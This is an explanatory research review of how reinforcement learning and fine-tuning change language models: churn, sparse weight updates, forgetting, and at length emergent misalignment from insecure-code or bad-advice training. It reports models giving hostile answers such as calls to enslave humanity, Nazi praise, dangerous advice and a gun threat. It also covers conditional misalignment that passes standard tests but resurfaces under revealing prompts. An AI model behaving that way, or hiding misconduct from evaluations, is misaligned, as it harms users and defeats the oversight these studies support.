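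PPO's clipping has a related weakness, because it applies only to situations in the current batch. Tang and Berseth point out that the policy can still move outside the permitted range in other situations, including ones from earlier batches.

Their remedy, a penalty for changing the network's outputs on the reference batch, reduced churn and improved performance in most of their tests. With PPO on a simulated four-legged robot and networks four times the usual width, the average score rose from about 3,010 to 4,920.

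Schaul and colleagues found that churn helps agents explore. DoubleDQN often learned well with no deliberately random actions, but in most games its performance collapsed when the experimenters also removed most of the churn from its behaviour. This doesn't contradict the previous finding, because exploration needs much less churn than DQN produces. Refreshing the network that chose the actions only once every 1,000 or so updates preserved most of the benefit.

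### A few changed positions in a language model

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the base language model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. One version, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO, and the other with DAPO, a related method that has no KL penalty and a looser limit on raising a token's probability.

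The team took answers that each trained model had written to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. At every position they gave both models the same preceding text and compared their probabilities for the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\pi_{\text{base}}+\pi_{\text{RL}})$$

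The divergence is 0 when the two models agree exactly and at most $\log 2$, about 0.69. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. Where reinforcement learning changed the probabilities strongly, it mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

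The few changed positions account for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The team let one model write an answer but drew the next token from the other wherever the two diverged by more than a threshold. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Main writer | Tokens from | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
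| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

The procedure uses both models at every position to decide where to swap, so it can't improve the base model without the trained one. But it shows that two policies can be almost the same at most positions and still produce very different results. Dispositions could also differ in this way, since whether an answer is candid may depend on a few words.

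The divergence is also insensitive to changes in uncommon behaviour. If a single token determined whether the greeting appeared in the worked example, the greeting's rise from 4.7% to 26.9% would give a divergence of only 0.05, and the Qwen team's cutoff for a high-divergence position was 0.1. A rise from one answer in 22,000 to one in 3,000 would give about 0.00006. Near-zero divergence therefore doesn't rule out a large relative increase in a rare behaviour. The team also measured divergence on answers to maths and science questions, where many dispositions wouldn't show up.

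### Sparse changes in the weights

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most of a language model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. When they repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, they got models nearly identical to the originals.

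Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), rounding to this format erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. Training programs often keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes add up until some of them appear in the rounded weights. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the share of unchanged weights fell as training went on.

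Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated a run in the more precise float32 format. The model performed just as well, but the sparsity disappeared. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a stricter test for unchanged weights and still found 36% to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. They argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because the visible changes keep occurring in the same regions of the network.

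Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in either run of a pair changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. Training for different purposes thus tends to change some of the same weights. Preventing hitchhiking would require it to change separate ones. Mukherjee and colleagues also found changes in nearly every weight matrix.

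Whether the changes are also simple depends on the measure. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices had nearly full rank, meaning they contained almost as many independent directions as possible. But rank counts weak directions as well as strong ones. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes an earlier result in which the strongest direction of each update, scaled up to the size of the full update, recovered nearly all of the reasoning ability. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) found that this direction's share of the update grows early in training. The direction is more dominant with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

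The number of weights changed is a poor guide to how much else has changed, because a tiny change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers (26 bytes) attached to a model with eight billion weights. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance.

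### Why the two pictures differ

The Atari study counts flips after every update, including flips back, while the language-model study compares only the start and end of training. This difference alone makes the Atari totals larger. Each flip also counts fully, however little the estimates changed. If two actions have almost equal estimates, a tiny change in the weights is enough to reverse their order, which fits the finding that wider gaps reduce churn.

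A language model's probabilities change gradually, and a given shift in log-odds hardly moves probabilities already close to 0 or 1, as in the worked example. In the Qwen team's study, the positions that barely changed were mostly ones where the models were already confident.

The Atari agents start with random weights and learn from noisy estimates of future score, whereas the language model has already learned to predict text before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning then makes small adjustments, mostly to outputs that were already likely. A single update is usually too small to change a given weight stored in bfloat16.

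Some deep networks churn less than DQN. Schaul and colleagues trained a digit classifier from scratch, and its label for an average image changed only about ten times in the whole run. Tang and Berseth found churn in PPO agents trained from scratch, so it isn't limited to value-based agents. The Atari agents and the language model differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes.

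### Forgetting

Research on forgetting tests abilities that the training task never exercises, so any decline must come through shared weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty). They tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction-following and programming. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning barely changed the benchmark scores, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion weights. Their tests included two safety datasets as well as measures of academic ability.

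Reinforcement learning probably causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it uses on-policy data, which are answers sampled from the model's current policy. Training on these mostly shifts probability among answers the model might already give, whereas training on a teacher's answers can move it far from its usual outputs. Reinforcement learning also differs in that it learns from wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two factors separately. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from an outside source caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that the KL penalty made little difference in most of their settings, and that supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting if the model generated new training answers at the start of each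 pass through the data.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove a related result for a simple linear model in which several tokens express the same correct answer in different styles. If the model starts with no preference between styles, reinforcement learning with exact gradients never creates one. Supervised fine-tuning copies the teacher's preference, and under certain conditions this makes the model get earlier questions wrong, even though every example was correct. The reinforcement learning result depends on the neutral start, but a pretrained model already has preferences, and Li and colleagues showed that training can strengthen them.

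Supervised fine-tuning isn't always worse than reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model fine-tuned on answers from a larger Qwen model beat the reinforcement-learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside its training. A Gemma model fine-tuned on answers from the same teacher forgot much more.

### Why the training prompts can't settle it

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that a model's KL divergence from the original, measured only on the new task, predicts how much it forgets. They trained a small network to recognize digits and clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In their language-model experiments, KL divergence explained 71%.

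This is a correlation across training runs, and it doesn't limit how much any one run can change the model's behaviour outside its training data. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), greater divergence on the training data was associated with more forgetting for one dataset, but often with less for another. Each comparison had only six data points, so the reversal may be due to chance.

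Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a bound that does hold. If $\eta$ is the expected reward on an old task, $\tilde\pi$ the policy before new training and $\pi$ the policy after it, then

$$|\eta(\tilde\pi)-\eta(\pi)|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

Here $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token, taken over the old task's prompts and text written by the old policy. The usual KL penalty controls the divergence on the new task's prompts, which does not appear in the formula. Even if the average divergence on the old task's prompts is small, the bound allows a sizeable drop. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 1,000 tokens and an average divergence of 0.0001, the drop can be as large as 22 percentage points.

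Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent visual reasoning tasks in sequence. With GRPO, accuracy on each task averaged 59.3% right after training on it and 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts raised GRPO's final average to 52.2% in this model, but it did not help consistently across three model sizes and it slowed learning. With a method that limited changes to the weights that had moved most in earlier tasks, average accuracy fell from 69.7% to 67.3%.

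On 11 benchmarks outside the sequence, GRPO lowered the model's average score from 59.5% to 53.1%. The score on MathVista, a test of visual maths, still rose from 56.9% to 65.1%, while the score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 47.6%.

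## Fine-tuning on insecure code and the misconduct it spread

Narrow training can change how a model treats people as well as what it can do. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and again in a *Nature* article in January 2026. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give hostile and dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment involved no reward.

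### The training data and the test

Each of the 6,000 training examples paired a request for Python code with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The user hadn't asked for the vulnerability and wasn't told about it. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Anthropic's model Claude had written the code for an earlier dataset. Betley and colleagues removed comments and variable names that referred to security, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether each example contained a vulnerability.

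They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples. The model rarely wrote insecure code before training but did so more than 80% of the time afterwards, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the article (2026).

The test consisted of open-ended questions, eight of which became the standard set. One asks how to make a quick buck, another offers to grant the model a wish, and a third comes from a bored user. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that nonsense from a damaged model isn't counted as misaligned.

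The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also lists praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and lies about facts. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell to 47.4%.

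### Selected and pre-registered questions

Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point this out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, and note that the rate on 48 pre-registered questions was only 6%. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves on questions of this general kind. It is also close to the 5% that another GPT-4o scored on the same questions after Betley and colleagues had deliberately removed its safeguards.

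Selection exaggerated the rate but didn't create the effect, since GPT-4o also changed on tests that other researchers wrote. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with six benchmarks, including 240 unfinished sentences they wrote for the model to complete. Misaligned answers became more common on all six, by 13 percentage points on the new sentences and by 23 on a test of deception. One of these sentences begins with someone betraying the speaker's trust. In completions by DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, the speaker ended the friendship after the model was trained on secure code, and threatened the person with a gun after it was trained on insecure code.

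*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect in GPT-4o with newly generated insecure answers, 44 of the original questions and a stricter grader. The researchers also read samples of the high-scoring answers to confirm that most were malicious. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, although it reused the eight selected questions.

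The exact percentages depend on which model judges the answers. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 completions, the scores agreed only moderately. The effect is weaker and less consistent in many open models. *In-Training Defenses*, for example, reports that Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on insecure code, 1.3% after secure code and 0.1% before fine-tuning.

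### What the two controls rule out

Betley and colleagues trained further models on two control datasets. One kept the requests and changed the answers, and the other kept the answers and changed the requests:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the answer contains | Broad misconduct on the standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
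| Secure | Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a stated legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

The secure control shows that training on code isn't enough to produce the effect. The educational control is more informative, because its models learned to reproduce exactly the same answers as the insecure models, and only the request was different. Betley and colleagues suggested that a helpful assistant would write the educational answers, whereas the insecure answers make sense only if the assistant means harm.

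The result of the educational control fits the gradient formula, in which an answer's influence also depends on its prompt. The gap between the model's prediction and the example is probably smaller when the user has asked for insecure code, because the model is already more likely to write it. The similarity to other prompts may also differ, since answering an open request is unlike deceiving someone. The control changes both factors at once, so it can't show which matters more.

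Fine-tuning can spread misalignment even when the training answers aren't malicious. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became more misaligned, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associates the odd preferences with ill intent. If so, the behaviour that training spreads depends on the model's associations, which may not match what a person would notice in the data.

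### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Fine-tuning might also cause misconduct by making the model forget its safety training, whatever the examples contain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, and some of their results fit it. They trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the most upvoted answers led to some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted ones led to more. The small rise in misalignment after secure-code training in Qwen2.5-7B also fits this explanation.

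Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as how it answered vulnerable users. Training on incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as ordinary GPT-4o after the same training. This model had little safety training to forget, so the examples must have added something.

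Wang and colleagues wrote correct and incorrect answers in eight areas other than programming, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any one area led to broad misconduct, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

### Forcing the model to learn only the bad advice

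Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes misaligned more broadly and doesn't just learn to give bad medical advice. They used advice instead of code because insecure code has a weak effect in open models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fine-tuned on insecure code gives misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and a third of its answers are incoherent. In earlier work, several of the same researchers had used GPT-4o to generate datasets of harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Training on one of these datasets gave Qwen2.5-32B misalignment rates between 18% and 39%, and over 99% of its answers were coherent.

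These datasets, such as bad medical advice, resemble the test more than insecure code does, because both they and the test consist of everyday questions with answers in plain English. The higher rates therefore don't show that narrow training spreads equally well between very different tasks. But the models did not just repeat their training topic. After training on extreme sports, 90% of the misaligned answers were about other topics.

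Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice from other areas did not separate the two behaviours, and the model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the examples were bad. The broad misconduct disappeared completely only when the researchers diluted the bad advice so much that the model gave it in less than 5% of its medical answers.

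They succeeded with a KL penalty on other domains. The training objective was

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{other}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the tokens of the bad medical answers. The second is the KL divergence from the original model on good and bad advice about other subjects, such as finance. A large $\lambda$ heavily penalises changes outside medicine. Trained with this objective, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

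The model can therefore learn a narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning finds the general one instead. A penalty that is too weak can seem to work when it hasn't. Some models had a misalignment rate of 0%, but broad misconduct appeared when the researchers scaled up the learned weight changes. Those models had still learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show in the test.

### Why the general solution wins

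Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the model's activations, a very small LoRA, and a larger LoRA.

They first measured how efficiently each solution fitted the medical data. They multiplied the learned change by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each one. The general solution reached a lower minimum, usually with a smaller change to the model. They then tested robustness by mixing noise into the learned parameters:

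$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$$

Here $x$ is the learned change and $y$ is random noise perpendicular to it. As $\varepsilon$ grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution in every form. The general solution also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that it uses a distinction the model had already learned from that kind of text.

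A model that misbehaves everywhere fits medical examples better than one that misbehaves only in medicine, possibly because the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others. Suppose the narrow model assigns the example answer a probability of 0.95 on 95% of the questions but only 0.01 on the other 5%, which it misclassifies as non-medical. Its average probability is just over 0.90, but its loss is 0.28. A model that assigns 0.90 every time has a loss of only 0.11, because log loss weights rare large errors heavily. This explanation is a hypothesis, and models usually recognize medical questions easily, but even slight doubt about borderline cases would raise the narrow model's loss somewhat.

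The comparison of losses also has a weakness, because the researchers obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty, which would be expected to worsen the fit to the medical data. A further test partly answers this objection. When the researchers removed the penalty from a narrowly trained model and continued training, the model returned to the general solution, so ordinary training would not have stayed at the narrow one.

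The three-weight example shows how a change that affects several behaviours can be smaller than one that affects only the trained behaviour. To bring behaviour A to 98.2% without affecting B, training would have to raise A's private weight by 4. Ordinary training raised the private weight and the shared weight by 2 each, a total distance of 2.83. If the shared weight counted three times as much towards both behaviours, the distance would be about 1.3, and B would end at 65% instead of 26.9%. Gradient descent makes the largest changes to the weights that most affect the loss on the training examples. If those weights also control a broad disposition, the disposition changes too.

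Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell, and no schedule clearly reduced misalignment while fitting the training data equally well. They tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset, so other training methods might do better.

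### A penalty on the training data itself

*In-Training Defenses* applied its KL penalty to the bad examples themselves. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced broad misalignment after medical training from 19.8% to 1.6% and bad medical advice from 51.7% to 35.8%.

The same penalty can also block useful learning, because it does not distinguish unwanted changes from necessary ones. When models were trained to simplify algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but the model with the penalty stayed at 0% to 1%. Soligo and colleagues avoided this problem by applying their penalty only outside medicine, but they had to supply examples of the areas they wanted to protect.

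Adding selected safe examples was the most successful defence overall. The selection favoured answers that were likely under an aligned model and unlikely under misaligned ones, and left out refusals. With 5% extra data, broad misalignment fell by 94% on average across four datasets, but the models still learned the bad behaviour in the training domain.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also change what the training examples imply. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the examples, and leave it out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues developed the method in parallel with Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025).

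Tan and colleagues tested whether asking for an unwanted behaviour during training would stop the model from learning it. They first trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model then answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. They then trained it on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. Without that instruction, the model still wrote insecure code, but its broader misconduct almost disappeared. A similar instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour did not prevent the misconduct.

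They suggest that the instruction makes the example less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This corresponds to a smaller gap in the gradient formula. In support of this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training also protected better against learning it. The educational dataset probably works the same way, since its requests also include a reason for the assistant to write insecure code.

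The method works better in some settings than in others. *In-Training Defenses* found that it only roughly halved broad misalignment from medical data in Qwen2.5-7B, from 19.8% to 9.8%.

### Conditional misalignment

A model can pass the standard questions and still have learned the broad misconduct. There was a hint of this in the original experiment, where GPT-4o's misalignment rate rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled its training data. Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for the misconduct: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards and inoculation prompting. All three left some conditional misalignment, which is misconduct that appears only when a prompt shares features with the training data or the inoculation prompt.

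Mixing ordinary conversation into the training data hid the misalignment from the standard test questions but did not remove it. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but to prompts that resembled the training data 22.3% of the time. The rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

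Training on good data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o's rate under the revealing prompts was 0.41%, still about ten times the standard rate.

Dubiński and colleagues also returned to the educational dataset. GPT-4.1 again behaved well on the standard questions, but its misalignment rate was 7.1% when the prompts resembled the educational requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under the same prompts, so the prompts alone did not cause the misconduct. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, with rates of 0.4% or less. So an innocent explanation in the request can reduce the spread but does not always eliminate it.

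With inoculation prompting, the outcome depended partly on which model wrote the training answers. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, the misalignment rate in the most revealing context was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. Training a model on its own outputs also led to less forgetting. Qwen3-32B, however, did not benefit from learning from its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training answers reduced the misalignment rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%, though part of the reduction appeared even with the reasoning text removed.

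A model learns the general solution most easily when nothing in the training data contradicts it. Good examples from other contexts do contradict it, so the model can fit the whole dataset better by learning when to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes the model's tendencies both overall and in particular contexts, and that the remedies mainly reverse the overall change. In the contexts where the model has learned to misbehave, the misconduct is as broad as before and covers subjects unrelated to the training task.

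Later work links the effect to the model's internal representations. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model represents them more like the inoculation context, and that this similarity predicts the behaviour's return better than the wording does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training, and the resulting models had the same weakness. Both results are consistent with the side effect being strongest in contexts the network processes most like the training examples, so a test that uses only neutral questions can miss it.

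### Imitation compared with reward

Emergent misalignment shows that training can change a model's disposition in situations that never occur in the training data. The training data contained no questions about GPT-4o's wishes or its view of humanity. In this respect, the experiment is a real counterpart to the example of the maths model and the request to cover up a theft.

The insecure-code experiment doesn't test the averaging-out argument, which depends on updates for and against a behaviour cancelling out. Imitation only makes the copied behaviour more likely, and all 6,000 training answers harmed the user without saying so. A maths run has no steady supply of bad behaviour to copy.

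The trained behaviour and the side effect were also closely related. Secretly inserting a vulnerability into someone's program is already misconduct, and extending it to other situations is a much smaller step than going from solving equations to being rude. The educational control shows how much this relation matters, since training on the same code caused far less misconduct elsewhere when the users in the training examples had asked for it. Someone who read only the answers could not have predicted which dataset would make the model hostile.

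Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning, so imitation isn't necessary for it. But because their grader gave higher scores to incorrect answers, the reward directly reinforced the bad advice, and only its spread to other subjects was a side effect.

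## Whether side effects have a consistent direction: the first training step measured

Fine-tuning on insecure code or harmful advice made models behave worse on unrelated questions. Whether side effects generally have a consistent direction matters because developers train a model on many tasks. Suppose each of 100 tasks shifts a model's honesty by the same small amount. The total is 100 times a single shift if the directions agree, but typically only about ten times if they are random, because most of the shifts cancel.

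In the three-weight example, the sign of the side effect depended on numbers chosen by hand. There are two main accounts of what determines the sign in a real network.

### Residue or inference

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations of why training on one task changes other behaviour. In the first, other behaviour changes only because it happens to share weights with the training task, so the meaning of the data does not determine whether the model becomes more or less rude.

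On the second account, the training data are evidence about what kind of author wrote them. A model that has learned to predict text by many authors represents what kind of author is writing, which helps it predict the text because someone who is reckless about medicine is often reckless about money too. Training on harmful medical answers strengthens the model's representation of a reckless author, because doing so makes those answers more probable, and this also changes its answers on every other subject. This "inference" is a change in the model's weights and doesn't require the model to reason.

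Wang and colleagues gave an early version of the second account. They found "misaligned persona" features, patterns in the model's internal activity, and showed that fine-tuning on incorrect answers activates them. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less misaligned.

On the inference account, the meaning of the data determines the sign of a side effect. Every dataset that suggests a reckless author should push an unrelated behaviour in the same direction, whatever the dataset's subject, and an innocent explanation for the data should weaken the effect. On the residue account, two harmful datasets could push that behaviour in opposite directions because fitting them relies on different weights.

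Agreement between different datasets is a better test than agreement between repeated runs, because residue isn't noise. If the same model learns from the same data twice, the training task and the unrelated behaviour share the same weights both times, at least at the start. Both accounts therefore predict that the side effect will have the same sign in both runs. If the sign changed with the random seed, the likely causes would be sampling noise or several solutions that fit the data about equally well.

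The two accounts are also compatible, because many behaviours use the representation of the author, so a side effect that passes through it still comes from something shared. The inference account adds a claim about what is shared and why the sign of the side effect is predictable.

### Measuring the pull before training starts

Nadaf measured how the first step of fine-tuning would affect misaligned answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The test set has 195 items in 75 clusters of related prompts. Each item pairs a prompt $x_i$ with a misaligned answer $y_i^{\text{bad}}$ and an aligned answer $y_i^{\text{good}}$ of similar length. Models already fine-tuned on harmful advice wrote both answers, so that the two would not differ simply because different models had written them. The margin is the difference between their log-probabilities, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

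$$m_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{\text{bad}}\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_i^{\text{good}}\mid x_i)}$$

A rise in the margin means the model has shifted from the aligned answer toward the misaligned one. Before fine-tuning, the margin averaged about −79, so the model strongly favoured the aligned answers. The margin can show changes too small to appear in the model's behaviour. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 sampled responses to the standard questions.

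The other ingredient is the direction of the first training step. Adam, which scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, has only one gradient to go on at the first step, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by practically the same amount, up or down. If $L_D$ is the training loss on dataset $D$, the direction of the step is

$$u_D=-\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L_D)$$

Nadaf then took the inner product

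$$R_i=\langle\nabla_\theta m_i,\;u_D\rangle$$

If $R_i$ is positive, the first step favours the misaligned answer to prompt $i$. $R_i$ is the gradient overlap from the general formula, except that it compares two answers instead of following one and uses Adam's step instead of the raw gradient.

Nadaf compared datasets using the cosine between the two vectors, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. In a space with $P$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt P$ in size. With roughly ten billion weights, that is about 0.00001. A cosine of 0.02 is therefore far larger than expected by chance, although the two directions are still nearly perpendicular.

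### A pull from ordinary text and a small tilt from bad intent

The cosines for the different datasets were as follows:

| Direction | Cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.0000029 |
| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | about 0.018 |
| Secure code | about 0.018 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary, benign chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with the link between request and answer scrambled | 0.0316 |

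Every dataset of real text pulled the model towards misaligned answers on average. Benign chat pulled more strongly than insecure code, and the scrambled code, whose answers no longer matched the requests, pulled most strongly. The size of the cosine therefore does not indicate how harmful the data are. Insecure code pulled the other way in 7 of the 75 clusters, where its cosine was negative.

This generic pull fits the residue account, because it doesn't depend on anything the text suggests about its author. Nadaf could not explain it. Where Nadaf tracked aligned and misaligned answers separately, both had become more likely. This counts against one possible explanation, that aligned answers resemble the model's usual style and so any further training would make them less likely.

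The comparison between insecure and educational code is more informative because the answers contain exactly the same code. The cosine was about 0.0014 higher for insecure code, or 7% of the generic pull, and the difference was positive in 52 of the 75 clusters (69%). The two datasets' cosines had a correlation of 0.99 across clusters, so comparing them within each cluster removed the shared variation and made the small difference detectable. A difference this consistent would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times.

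The requests in the two datasets differ in wording as well as in purpose, so the wording might explain the tilt. A related test makes this less likely. Nadaf introduced the training examples with text that made the bad behaviour unsurprising, as in inoculation prompting, and the pull towards misaligned answers fell. A scrambled introduction of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. Both results support the inference account, but the effect of intent is small compared with the pull from any real text.

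The generic pull may largely disappear in reinforcement learning, because a pull shared equally by all the answers in a GRPO group cancels out. A tilt that differs between the better and worse answers would remain. However, Nadaf tested only supervised fine-tuning.

### From the first step to the finished model

Nadaf then trained the model on each dataset with three random seeds and measured the margin at six points. The first-step measurement predicted which clusters would change most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. Nearly all of the change came in the first 20 steps. With insecure code, the average margin rose by 37.4 in those steps and by 39.5 over all 375. With educational code, the corresponding rises were 34.5 and 35.0.

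The educational data therefore produced almost nine-tenths as much change as the insecure data. The first-step measurement for one dataset also predicted the changes from the other dataset nearly as well as it predicted the changes from its own. The measurement can identify the prompts on which the margin moves easily, but it can't identify which dataset is dangerous.

The models' behaviour did not show the tilt. They gave misaligned answers to 1.8–5.2% of the standard questions after training on insecure code, and to 4.5–8.0% after training on educational code. If anything, this is the reverse of the order in the original experiment with GPT-4o.

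The log-probability of misaligned answers can also rise with almost no change in the model's behaviour. In another experiment, Nadaf trained the model on harmful data from four subjects or on a similar mixture of benign data. The harmful mixture raised this log-probability by about 128 on average, and the benign one by about 115. But the judge found 26.9% of the model's answers misaligned after the harmful mixture and only 1.0% after the benign one. A difference in log-probability that is small compared with the rise common to both mixtures can therefore accompany a large difference in behaviour.

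The first step also poorly predicts the direction of the whole run. Nadaf examined three published models that became misaligned after training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. The total change in their weights had a cosine of only 0.003 to 0.004 with the margin's gradient at the start, lower than the cosine for a first step on benign chat. The comparison is inexact because the datasets cover different subjects, but it shows that a long run can produce misalignment without following the direction that was steepest at the start.

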